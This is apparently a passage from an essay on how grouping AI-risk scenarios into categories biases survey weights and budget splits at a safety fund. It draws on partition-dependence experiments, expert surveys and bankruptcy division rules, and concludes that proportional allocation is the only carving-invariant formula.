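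Families above $75,000 received 5.3 percent of the aid when they were listed as one bracket and 50.6 percent when they were split into five. The choice of list accounted for 76 percent of the variation in how much went to families below that line (η² = .76). Both groups of participants gave more to poorer families, so they were not dividing the money evenly. But the second bracket on each list received about 22.5 percent, even though it covered families earning $20,000 on one list and $80,000 on the other. Participants who received financial aid themselves were somewhat more generous to poorer families, but Xing and colleagues found no sign that the list affected them less.

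In a second experiment, 98 people saw both lists side by side and filled in the one assigned by the last digit of their student number, so they could see that other participants were using different brackets. Families earning $75,000 or less still received 93.0 percent on one list and 51.7 percent on the other (η² = .63), and the effect was not reliably smaller than in the first experiment. Showing a fund's staff other ways to divide the risks and telling them that the categories are arbitrary may therefore not be enough to prevent the effect.

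Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, ran a larger, preregistered replication with 607 Americans recruited online. The gap between the two groups was 2.12 standard deviations, compared with 3.54 in the original. Li also repeated an experiment in which people divided donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. In the original, people gave the international fund 21 percent when all five funds were listed separately and 55 percent when the local funds were grouped under one heading. Li found the same effect, but it was smaller, at 0.43 standard deviations compared with 1.34 in the original.

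In *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2022), a reviewer of the replication plan suspected that an unsuitable statistical test had inflated the original result. The test may have inflated the effect size, but the gap at Wesleyan, more than 40 percentage points, doesn't depend on which test is used.

### When the effect is strong

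Three other experiments, with 300 participants, found no effect in adults. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) offered people several kinds of candy arranged in bowls, to see whether they would spread their choices over the bowls. The result held even when the method closely followed an earlier study by Fox, Ratner and Lieb that had reported an effect. Li's replication did not include that earlier study, so the two sets of results are compatible.

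In a zoo-feeding game, Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020, *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*) gave participants 12 food tokens to divide among four kinds of big cat. Two kinds had a box each and the other two shared a box. Dividing the tokens evenly among boxes would put a total of 8 in the two single boxes, while dividing them evenly among animals would put 6 there. Eighty adults put 6.16 there on average, which is not reliably different from 6. With five tokens, which could not be divided evenly, the boxes still had no detectable effect on how adults divided them. They did affect how 170 children divided them (d = 0.58), and the effect was larger among the younger children.

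The financial-aid task is closer to a fund's position than the candy or animal tasks are. Participants had to divide a fixed total, and their only guide to how much each entry should get was the vague principle that need matters. Adults choosing candy know what they like, and adults who want to be fair to four animals can count them, but someone weighing AI takeover against gradual disempowerment has no similar guide.

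The evidence on probabilities is more mixed. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, asked 603 people questions whose wording suggested different sets of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two answers, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. The average estimate was 31.9 percent with the first kind of wording and 26.7 percent with the second. For a question about a job candidate, the averages were 59.9 percent when the wording suggested two possibilities and 47.5 percent when it suggested ten. Most effects were weaker than in the original 2003 experiments. Ding and Feldman found no effect for a question about which of 30 stocks would rise the most, or for a choice between a sure $10 and a bet on one of those stocks.

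However, financial stakes do not reliably remove the bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) reports partition dependence in prediction market prices, including those for basketball and World Cup soccer.

A fund would normally consult specialists, so it matters whether expertise reduces the effect of grouping. In a study of wine choices, Fox, Ratner and Lieb found a weaker effect among people with more experience of wine. Li found the effect again but no sign that experience reduced it (p = .84). The reviewer had already objected that buying more bottles doesn't make someone an expert, so Li's result may be weak evidence about real specialists.

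*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reported that bias in probability estimates decreased as people knew more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis, whose field advises others on how to collect such estimates, were still susceptible to it. Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better than knowledge of the method. A panel chosen for technical skill may not know enough about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

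### A simple model of the bias

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of two parts: the support a person finds for the event, and a prior belief that all the listed possibilities are equally likely. A simple version for the weights of categories is

stated weight = *a* / *k* + (1 − *a*) × considered weight.

As before, *k* is the number of categories. The considered weight is the share of the total that a person would give a category after full reflection, and *a* measures how much the person relies on an even split, from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0, the person states their considered weights. If *a* is 1, the person gives each category 1/*k* of the total, so the answer depends only on the list.

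Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that the staff's considered weights are the ones in the $100 million example. Under carving A, misalignment has a considered weight of 70 percent, so its stated weight is 0.5/3 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 51.7 percent. Gradual disempowerment accounts for 15/70 of that category and so receives 11.1 percent of the total. Under carving C it is a category of its own, with a stated weight of 0.5/4 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 20 percent. The same calculation gives the other scenarios these percentages, if staff divide the weight inside each category correctly:

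| Scenario | Considered weight | Carving A | Carving B | Carving C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 40 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Secret loyalty | 15 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 15 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| Open power grab | 10 | 21.7 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Mass-harm misuse | 20 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 22.5 |

If the fund then paid out in proportion to stated weight, moving from carving A to carving C would give gradual disempowerment an extra $8.9 million, even though nobody had decided to split the money equally. That is half of what it gained under the equal split between categories.

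We can roughly estimate *a* from the experiments by dividing the gap between two groups' average answers by the gap that pure even splits would have produced. For Ding and Feldman's question about the hottest day, the answers differed by 5.3 points and the even splits by 35.7, so *a* is about 0.15. It is about 0.31 for the job candidate and 0.47 for another of their weather questions, so 0.5 is high for judgments of probability. At 0.15, gradual disempowerment would receive 13.8 percent under carving A and 16.5 percent under carving C, a much smaller difference than at 0.5. But Ding and Feldman only hinted at a set of possibilities through their wording, and a printed form with named categories might have a stronger effect.

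In the financial-aid experiment at Wesleyan, the same calculation gives 0.68, but the model fails there. To match both averages, participants would have to think, on reflection, that families earning $75,000 or less should get 119 percent of the aid, which is impossible. So they can't have been mixing one fixed opinion with an even split. The steady decline down both columns of the table suggests that they treated whichever list they saw as a scale of need and divided the money accordingly. Xing and colleagues mention research on a related idea, that people take the grouping itself as information.

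Something similar could happen at a fund. Staff who see gradual disempowerment listed beside misalignment may conclude that someone knowledgeable thinks the two are comparable. The list would then have changed their considered weights, and the fund could not recover the original ones by subtracting *a* / *k* from the answers.

### What surveys of AI risk have asked

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. In the first three, a single hostile superintelligence takes over the world, many AI systems seek influence and eventually escape human control, or AI systems pursue goals that are easy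 to measure instead of what people care about. The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI. The survey also offered "other scenarios" as an answer.

The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other" it was 20 percent. The averages were between 15 and 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other". An even split over the six entries would give each one 16.7 percent. Three of the entries concerned misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50 percent, the same as an even split would. If the survey had merged them into one entry, an even split over the resulting four entries would have given misaligned AI 25 percent.

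We would expect figures like these from partition dependence, but they don't show that it occurred. Individual answers were far from even. Ninety-six percent of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 percent or less, and 64 percent did so for at least three. Every scenario also received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. When people disagree this much, the scenarios' averages can be nearly equal even if the list influenced none of them. The scenarios might also have been about equally likely.

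The respondents' low confidence does suggest that the list could have mattered. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who know little about the options are more prone to the bias. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett could have tested for this bias by giving a random half of the researchers a list with the three misalignment scenarios merged, but they used only one list.

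In a more recent survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated each of the 24 kinds of risk in the domain system of Slattery and colleagues separately, instead of dividing a fixed total among them. Adding a twenty-fifth risk would therefore not have forced them to lower the other ratings. But if a funder used the ratings as weights and added them up by category, splitting a risk in two could still change its category's total weight, because the ratings for the two halves need not add up to the rating for the whole.

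The severity scale was also a list. For each risk, experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and an even split would put 20 percent on the catastrophic level. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current practices continued. With *a* at 0.3, someone whose considered probability was just under 6 percent would state 10 percent. The experts' figures may still be right, because the threshold for "catastrophic" included more than $100 billion in damage, which is well short of extinction, and many of the experts may believe such damage is likely. But a fund that multiplies these probabilities by the size of the harm should know that the number of severity levels could have affected the probabilities.

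In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various risks. Of the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, 43 wanted more resources for the risk of AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as permanent authoritarian states. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average answer was +0.78 for that category and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI. A funder can't read these answers as weights, because they concern changes from current spending and respondents could ask for more of everything. Some respondents also grouped the risks differently in their comments. One would have made an AI slowdown or pause a separate category and given it the highest rating. Another regarded the interests of digital minds, which the survey listed separately, as part of a broader category about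 making the future better.

All three surveys used a single list, so none of them can show how much specialists' weights depend on the categories.

### The principle of indifference

One defense of the even split is the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* states it as giving each of *K* mutually exclusive events a probability of 1/*K* when nothing is known about how likely they are. Without that knowledge, equal probabilities seem to be the only unbiased choice.

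But the principle gives different probabilities for different lists, even when the person using it is equally ignorant each time. Someone who knows nothing about AI risk might apply it first to the fund's categories, then to the scenarios inside each one. An open power grab then gets a probability of 1/3 under carving A, where it is alone in its category. It gets 1/9 under carving B, where it shares a category with two other scenarios, and 1/8 under carving C, where it shares a category with one. Applying the principle directly to the five scenarios gives 1/5.

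The six faces of a die are physically symmetric, which is a reason to count them as the basic possibilities, but there is no comparable reason to count misalignment, misuse and power concentration as the basic possibilities for AI. A person with no information would therefore assign weights that depend on the choice of categories, however careful they are, and could avoid this only by learning something about the scenarios.

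The statistician Peter Walley proposed a different escape in 1996, which was to stop insisting on a single probability. He imagined drawing marbles from a bag without knowing what colors it contains. He held that conclusions about the next marble should not depend on how one lists the possible colors, a requirement known as *representation invariance*. His method gives each event a lower and an upper probability. If the event has happened *m* times in *N* observations, these are

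lower = *m* / (*N* + *s*) and upper = (*m* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*),

where *s* is a fixed number that sets how cautious the method is. Walley suggested values between 1 and 2.

The number of categories does not appear in either formula. Suppose 3 of the first 10 marbles were red. With *s* = 2, the probability that the next one is red lies between 3/12 and 5/12, or 25 and 42 percent, however one classifies the other colors. A rule that goes back to Laplace adds one imaginary observation for each category on the list. It gives 4/12, or 33 percent, if the list is "red" and "not red", but 4/15, or 27 percent, if the list has five colors.

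With no observations, Walley's method gives a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, so it rules nothing out for an AI takeover, which has never happened. Halpern and Koller's theorem suggests a similar limit on invariant methods. A fund could count smaller incidents instead, such as attempts to plant hidden behavior in a model, but then it would have to assume that these incidents and the catastrophe are samples from the same population. The fund can use Walley's method to see which differences between its weights come from observations and which come from its list of categories. It still has to choose a number from each range before it can divide any money.

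Unlike calculated ranges, the ranges people give when asked can still depend on the partition. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports this dependence in two studies that asked ordinary people for lower and upper probabilities.

### Asking questions that depend less on the list

One remedy is to have each person fill in more than one list. A staff member could weight the categories under carvings A and C, divide each category's weight among its scenarios, and compare the results. If gradual disempowerment receives 11 percent on one list and 20 percent on the other, the staff member has to decide how much the scenario should get. The participants at Wesleyan saw both lists but filled in only one, so they never had to reconcile two answers. Their results show that seeing a second list is not enough, but they don't show whether filling in both would help.

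Another remedy is unpacking, which means spelling out what each category contains before asking for its weight. Fox and Clemen linked partition dependence to older research on fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When they removed some branches, people moved too little of the probability to "all other problems". The "other scenarios" entry in the 2020 survey could have received too little weight for the same reason, since most of the scenarios respondents had in mind had never been written up publicly.

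Unpacking only one category would raise its weight at the expense of the rest, so a fund should unpack all of them. It could go further and ask for weights on the individual scenarios, then add them up by category. With *a* at 0.5 and five scenarios, gradual disempowerment would get 17.5 percent, which is still too high but would be the same however the scenarios were grouped. The figure would still change with the list of scenarios, and splitting takeover in two would lower it to 15.8 percent.

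The fund can avoid showing people a full list of categories by asking for ratios. It asks how many times as much weight takeover deserves as gradual disempowerment, then asks about other pairs until it can work out all the weights. People might still lean toward treating the two members of a pair as equal. With *a* at 0.5, this would reduce a considered ratio of 40 to 15, or 2.7, to 1.6. But nobody can change the answer by redrawing the other categories, because the pair stays the same. The fund can also check the answers for consistency, because the ratio of takeover to misuse should equal the ratio of takeover to gradual disempowerment times the ratio of gradual disempowerment to misuse.

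*Interior Additivity* suggests removing the even-split part of the answer by subtraction. If the fund asks only yes-or-no questions, such as how likely it is that a catastrophe would come from misalignment as carving A defines it, an even split always means one half. With *a* at 0.5, a considered weight of 70 percent produces an answer of 0.25 + 0.35, or 60 percent. If the fund asks again with gradual disempowerment left out, the considered weight is 55 percent and the answer is 52.5 percent. Leaving out takeover instead lowers the answer to 40 percent. The differences are 7.5 points for gradual disempowerment and 20 points for takeover, which match the considered ratio of 15 to 40.

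*Interior Additivity* reports preliminary evidence that a method based on this property reduces partition dependence. The method would need many respondents because small errors in the answers become large errors in the differences. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5 percent would report 52.5 as 50 or 55, and the difference for gradual disempowerment would then be 10 points or 5. The subtraction also works only if people mix a stable opinion with an even split, which the participants at Wesleyan did not do.

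## Turning weights into budget shares

A fund needs a formula to turn its weights into money. This section takes the weights in the $100 million example as given, although in a real fund the list of categories people saw may already have distorted the weights they gave. The equal split ignores the weights. Formulas that use them do better, but most still give takeover work a different amount when the risks are divided into categories differently.

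### Five formulas and the money for takeover

The fund could make each category's share proportional to the square root of its weight, while still dividing the money within each category by weight. This is a compromise between equal and proportional shares, and it might suit a fund that doesn't want its largest estimate to dominate the budget.

Under carving A, the category weights are 70, 20 and 10, and their square roots are 8.37, 4.47 and 3.16, which sum to 16.00. Misalignment gets 8.37/16.00 of the budget, or $52.3 million, and takeover gets 40/70 of that, or $29.9 million. Under carving B, takeover has its own category and gets $36.9 million. It still has its own category under carving C, but gets $32.2 million because there are now four categories.

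The fund could instead use proportional shares with a floor of 15 percent per category, so that every field can keep some staff. Under carving A, power concentration has a weight of 10, so the floor raises its share from $10 million to $15 million. Misalignment and misuse divide the other $85 million in the ratio 70 to 20, which leaves takeover with $37.8 million. Under carvings B and C, every category weighs at least 15, so the floor has no effect and takeover gets $40 million.

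The table gives the money for takeover, in millions of dollars, and adds a formula based on squared weights, which favors the largest categories.

| Formula between categories | Carving A | Carving B | Carving C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 19.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Square root of weight | 29.9 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Square of weight | 51.9 | 44.4 | 56.1 |
| Proportional, with a 15% floor | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
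| Proportional | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Using square roots instead of equal shares roughly halves the ranges for takeover (from $14.3 million to $7.1 million) and gradual disempowerment (from $17.9 million to $8.5 million). But gradual disempowerment still gets $11.2 million under carving A and $19.7 million under carving C.

The floor seems to have little effect here, but it matters more as the number of categories grows. If every scenario had its own category, the floor would raise the open power grab to $15 million. Paying for that increase would push secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment below 15 percent, so the fund would have to top them up too, and takeover would fall to $36.7 million. With six categories, the floors alone commit 90 percent of the budget, and with seven they exceed it. A fund that wants to guarantee a minimum can set it for a scenario instead of a category. If it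 promised $15 million for work on open power grabs, regardless of their category, takeover would get $37.8 million under all three sets of categories.

### Why only proportional shares pass

Let *f* be a formula that turns a category's weight into a positive score, and let each category's share be its score divided by the sum of all the scores. For equal shares *f*(*w*) = 1, for square roots *f*(*w*) = √*w*, and for proportional shares *f*(*w*) = *w*. With three categories of weights *a*, *b* and *c*, the third gets

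*f*(*c*) / (*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) + *f*(*c*)).

If the staff merge the first two, the third gets

*f*(*c*) / (*f*(*a* + *b*) + *f*(*c*)).

The scenarios in the third category are the same as before, so a carving-invariant rule must pay them the same amount. The two expressions are equal only if

*f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Scoring each category by the square root of its weight fails this condition. Carving B has one power concentration category with a weight of 40 and a score of 6.32. Carving C splits it into categories with weights of 25 and 15, whose scores add up to 8.87, so the other categories get less money. Squaring the weights fails in the other direction, because the split lowers the combined score from 1,600 (40²) to 850 (25² + 15²).

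Setting *a* equal to *b* in the condition gives *f*(2*a*) = 2*f*(*a*), and repeating the step gives *f*(*na*) = *nf*(*a*) for any whole number *n*. A category of 40 points therefore scores 40 times as much as a category of one point, and a category of half a point scores half as much. In the same way, *f*(*w*) = *w* × *f*(1) for every weight *w* that is a fraction. If *f* is also monotonic, meaning that a heavier category never scores less than a lighter one, the formula holds for the remaining weights too, because each of them lies between fractions as close to it as we like. The constant *f*(1) cancels out of the shares, so each category's share of the budget is its weight divided by the total weight.

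Monotonicity doesn't need to be a separate assumption. Scores are positive, so *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) is always more than *f*(*a*), and the condition therefore implies that heavier categories score more.

The argument needs at least three categories. With only two, merging them leaves no other category whose share could change. A fund that would only ever have two categories could therefore use square roots without failing this test, but the test applies once the fund can split either of them.

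Carving invariance also determines the formula inside categories. That formula sets every amount if one category holds all five scenarios, while the formula between categories sets every amount if each scenario has its own category. The amounts must be the same in both cases, so both formulas have to be proportional.

One remaining assumption is that each category's score depends only on its own weight. The 15 percent floor breaks this assumption, because the amount misalignment gets can depend on whether another category falls below the floor. Economists who study bankruptcy have proved a result that also covers such rules.

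### Dividing an estate among claimants

When a bankrupt firm owes more than it owns, someone has to divide what is left, called the estate, among creditors with claims of different sizes. Barry O'Neill introduced the modern version of this problem in 1982. A fund can treat its budget as the estate, the risk categories as creditors and their weights as claims.

The *proportional rule* pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim. *Constrained equal awards* pays every creditor the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. *Constrained equal losses* makes every creditor lose the same amount, except that nobody ends up with less than zero.

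Creditors can merge or split their claims, much as a fund's staff can redraw categories. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (De Frutos, 1999) gives the examples of a husband and wife who present themselves as one creditor and a bank that divides its claim among its subsidiaries. A rule is *merging-proof* if no group of claimants can increase its total award by combining its claims into one. It is *splitting-proof* if no claimant can increase its total award by dividing its claim among several claimants.

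Constrained equal awards can reward splitting a claim, while constrained equal losses can reward merging claims. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) shows this with a small example in which two creditors each claim 2 from an estate of 2. Under either rule, each gets 1. If one of them splits the claim into two claims of 1, constrained equal awards gives 2/3 to each of the three claims, so the creditor who split gets 4/3 in total. Constrained equal losses gives 1/3 to each of the two small claims and 4/3 to the large one. The two small claimants then have 2/3 between them and could raise that to 1 by merging.

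To apply these rules, suppose the fund has $100 million and organizations working on the five scenarios request $2 million for each point of weight, or $200 million in all. In carving B, power concentration has a claim of $80 million. Carving C splits this claim into $50 million for power concentration and $30 million for gradual disempowerment. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Takeover, B | Takeover, C | The $80 million claim, B | The same claim in two parts, C |
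|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 33.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Constrained equal losses | 46.7 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 30.0 |
| Proportional | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

A program officer responsible for both risks would want two budget lines under constrained equal awards and one line under constrained equal losses.

Some rules can reward both splitting and merging claims. The Talmud rule, which economists reconstructed from ancient rulings on estates, applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim when the estate is less than half the total claims. When the estate is larger, it pays half of every claim and divides the rest by constrained equal losses. De Frutos gives an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. With an estate of 400, the largest creditor gets 125 but could get 175 by splitting the claim in half. With an estate of 700, the two smallest creditors get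 about 167 together but could get 200 by merging their claims. A fund using this rule would reward splitting when money was short and merging when it was more plentiful.

De Frutos proved that the proportional rule is the only one that is both merging-proof and splitting-proof. She assumes that the rule pays out the whole estate, never pays a negative amount and works for any number of claimants. She doesn't assume that shares come from scores, and she derives equal awards for equal claims instead of assuming them.

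The fund's numbers illustrate the idea of the proof. If the total weight of 100 is split into a hundred categories of one point each, each category gets $1 million, because equal claims get equal awards. If forty of those categories are then merged into takeover, takeover must get exactly $40 million. If it got more, the forty categories would gain by merging, and if it got less, takeover would gain by splitting. Similar steps determine the amounts for the other scenarios.

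Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, reached the same conclusion about Bitcoin, where miners earn rewards for contributing computing power. A miner can split that power among several accounts, and several miners can pool theirs. They showed that rewards based on square roots encourage splitting, while rewards based on squares encourage pooling. Only proportional rewards resist both, if the system treats miners alike and always pays out the full reward. If it may withhold part of the reward, it can also pay out a fraction that depends on the total computing power, divided proportionally. A fund could likewise keep some money in reserve without breaking carving-invariance, as long as the size of the reserve depended on the total weight and not on the categories.

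Later work has varied the assumptions without finding a second rule. *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* (Ju, 2003) describes the rules that resist splitting a claim into two, and those that resist merging two claims, under some standard conditions. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) shows that ruling out gains from merging and splitting among identical claimants is enough to single out the same rule, provided that claims are positive fractions or whole numbers.

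Schlegel described a continuous family of rules that runs from constrained equal awards to constrained equal losses, with the proportional rule in between. Rules on the equal-awards side are merging-proof, those on the equal-losses side are splitting-proof, and only the proportional rule is both. In *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) found the same for futures exchanges, which sometimes have to shrink traders' profitable positions and decide how much each account loses.

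De Frutos thought that requiring both properties could be too demanding. Married taxpayers can choose to file a joint return, for example, but a single taxpayer can't split into two, so a tax rule may only need to be merging-proof. A fund can't relax the requirement, because its staff can split or merge headings whenever they like.

*The Proportional Rule for Multi-Issue Bankruptcy Problems* (Moreno-Ternero, 2009) comes closest to describing a fund's procedure. One of its examples is a science foundation whose applicants request money under headings such as salaries, equipment and travel. The foundation could treat every request as a separate claim on one pot, or it could divide the money first between headings and then between the applicants under each heading, using the same rule both times.

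Moreno-Ternero works through a case with a budget of 5, requests of 1 and 4 under the first heading, and requests of 5 and 2 under the second. If the foundation divides the budget among all four requests at once, constrained equal awards pays 1 on the smallest request and 1.33 on each of the others. If the foundation divides by heading first, each heading gets 2.5. The rule then pays 1 and 1.5 on the requests under the first heading and 1.25 on each request under the second. Moreno-Ternero proved that, among rules that ignore claimants' names and are unaffected by adding claims of zero, only the proportional rule always gives the same result under both procedures.

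### Rules that pass a weaker test

More rules resist manipulation if the fund fixes the number of categories and allows only reassignment. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, asked which rules prevent a group from gaining by moving claims among its members. Constrained equal awards does not prevent this. With claims of 1, 3 and 3 and an estate of 6, it pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second claimant transfers one unit of claim to the first, each claimant gets 2, so the first two together get 4 instead of 3.5.

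Equal division passes this test, and so does a mixture of equal and proportional division. Suppose the fund gives each category a base grant of $10 million and divides the rest by weight. Switching from carving A to carving B, which only reassigns scenarios, leaves misuse at $24 million and the other two categories at a combined $76 million.

But the test covers only totals for groups of categories, and the money for takeover still rises from $33.7 million to $38 million. Carving C also adds a fourth base grant, which cuts the money for misuse to $22 million. Even a category with no weight would get a $10 million base grant. Ju and colleagues show that a rule that resists both merging and splitting must give nothing to a claimant with no claim, and must pay the others the same amounts whether or not that claimant is listed.

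A fund can also avoid depending on the categories by applying its formula directly to the scenarios. Using the square roots of the five scenario weights gives takeover $29.1 million under every carving. However, like an equal split among scenarios, this rule depends on the list of scenarios. Splitting takeover into fast and slow versions with weights of 20 each raises its total to $36.8 million. Proportional shares would still give takeover $40 million, as long as the two weights added up to 40.

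Ju and colleagues also show, more usefully for a fund, that the proportional rule can use several numbers for each risk. A fund could divide 70 percent of its budget according to expected deaths and 30 percent according to expected loss of political freedom. If open power grabs accounted for 5 percent of the deaths and 30 percent of the lost freedom, they would get 3.5 + 9 = 12.5 percent of the budget, however the fund divided the risks into categories. This partly answers Kaplan and Garrick's complaint that a single number hides the differences between risks. The fund still has to choose the measures and how much money to allocate according to each, and splitting one measure into two could change the result unless the fund also split that measure's money between them.

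### Weights that add up

Proportional shares stay the same across carvings only if each category's weight equals the sum of its scenarios' weights. That fails when a scenario appears in two categories. Secret loyalty, for example, could count as both misalignment and power concentration. If staff add its 15 points to both categories in carving C, the total weight becomes 115. Work on secret loyalty then gets 30/115 of the budget, or $26.1 million instead of $15 million, while takeover falls to $34.8 million.

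To fix this, the fund has to isolate secret loyalty and give it a single weight of 15 before deciding where to put it. The category totals aren't enough, because they don't show how much of the weight overlaps. If two program officers will share responsibility for secret loyalty, the fund can assign 7.5 points to each officer's budget line.

Some researchers have studied how to divide money without removing the overlap. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) extends the proportional rule to claims that fall under several issues at once. The extended rule still prevents claimants from gaining by splitting their claims, but it prevents gains from merging only for a restricted kind of merger.

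Overlap can also arise between events. Suppose two independent catastrophes each have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. Their probabilities add up to 20 percent, but the chance that at least one happens is 19 percent. A fund that merged them into one category and estimated its probability directly would give it slightly less weight than the two separate categories have in total. The fund can avoid this discrepancy by counting each catastrophe only if it happens first.

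The division also depends on how a fund combines different people's weights. Suppose one staff member gives secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment 5 each, a second gives them 5 and 25, and a third gives them 25 and 5. The median for each scenario is 5, so the pair gets 10. If the fund instead treats the pair as one category and adds each person's weights first, the totals are 10, 30 and 30, and the pair gets the median of 30, three times as much.

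Averages don't have this problem. The average is 11.7 for each scenario and 23.3 for the pair, whichever way the fund calculates it. Ju and colleagues derive an older result by McConway about pooling forecasts over at least three possible outcomes. If one formula calculates the pooled probability of every group of outcomes using only the probability each forecaster gave to that group, the formula must be a weighted average.

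### Exaggerated weights and risks with nothing to fund

Even when program officers can't gain by redrawing the categories, they can do so by exaggerating a weight. If an officer persuades the fund to raise the weight on gradual disempowerment from 15 to 25 and nothing else changes, its funding rises from $15 million to $22.7 million, or 25/110 of the budget.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies this problem for creditors who may lie about what they are owed. In its model, creditors pay for every dollar they claim, for example to gather evidence, and penalties make false claims cost at least as much per dollar as true ones. Under the proportional rule, creditors reliably tell the truth only if proving an honest claim is free and a false claim costs at least as much as the amount falsely claimed.

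Zumer and colleagues found that a relative of the Talmud rule does better. It encourages honesty among four creditors as long as true claims cost no more than 25 cents per dollar and false ones cost at least 75 cents. But those limits and the rule both change with the number of creditors. The rule also can't resist both merging and splitting, by de Frutos's theorem. The parallel with a fund is loose, since program officers don't pay fines for overstating a risk, but it suggests that the rule that best resists regrouping may not be the best at discouraging exaggeration. A fund that uses proportional shares should therefore have someone other than the program officers check the weights.

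Even with honest weights that add up, proportional shares may spend money badly. A weight measures how much a risk matters, but a grant does good only if there is useful work to fund. Suppose the fund can find only $10 million of worthwhile projects on takeover. The proportional rule still assigns takeover $40 million under every carving, so $30 million would go to weak projects or sit unspent. The fund might also have to turn down excellent projects on mass-harm misuse because that budget stops at $20 million. The same problem can arise more gradually if each extra dollar for a risk does less good than the one before.

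## Giving similar categories a shared weight

Proportional shares require weights, but a fund that has no weights it trusts may still be able to judge how similar its categories are. Its staff might not know whether misalignment matters more than misuse, yet agree that misalignment is more like secret loyalty than it is like misuse. An equal split doesn't account for similarity. If someone adds "rogue AI" to a list of four categories that already includes misalignment, the other three categories each drop from 25 to 20 percent of the budget, while the two near-synonyms get 40 percent between them.

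A better method would give the two near-copies together roughly what one of them would have received alone, and leave the other shares almost unchanged. Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact duplicates, which the fund can delete. For example, voting rules that are unaffected by perfect copies of a candidate generally lose that property when the copies are only approximate, according to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026).

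Two related papers address near-duplicates. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) wanted to combine an AI model's scores on many tasks into one benchmark score without favoring models that do well on a skill that several tasks test. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) wanted to stop influence campaigns from flooding a news feed with variations of one message. Neither paper discusses budgets or AI risk, so using their methods to divide a safety budget is an extrapolation.

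### What the weights should satisfy

Both papers start from a set of items and a distance between every two of them. Berriaud and Wattenhofer ask for five properties:

- Positivity: every item gets some weight.
- Symmetry: items with interchangeable positions in the pattern of distances get the same weight.
- Clone fairness: items that nearly coincide get nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
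- Locality: adding a near-copy of one item barely affects items beyond a set distance from it.

Locality doesn't restrict the weights of items close to the copy. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a stronger rule, requiring the copies together to get exactly what the original had, conflicts with clone fairness. Suppose a list contains misuse and three very similar versions of misalignment, two of them almost indistinguishable. If those two count as one, misuse gets a half and the two remaining versions of misalignment get a quarter each. The indistinguishable pair then has to divide its quarter, so each gets an eighth while the third version gets twice as much, although all three are nearly the same. Berriaud and Wattenhofer kept clone fairness and adopted locality instead of the stronger rule.

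In this construction, each item is the center of a ball of fixed radius. The item is assigned all the volume that only its ball covers and an equal share of any volume where its ball overlaps others. Its weight is its assigned volume divided by the total volume the balls cover.

On a line, each category's ball is an interval. If misalignment and misuse are far apart and the radius is 1, each covers a length of 2 and gets half the weight. If rogue AI is then added at a distance of 0.2 from misalignment, their intervals overlap for a length of 1.8. Each of these two is credited with the 0.2 that only it covers plus half of the overlap, or 1.1 in all. The total length covered is now 4.2, so misuse gets 2/4.2, or 47.6 percent of the weight, and misalignment and rogue AI get 26.2 percent each. An equal split among the three would have cut misuse to 33.3 percent.

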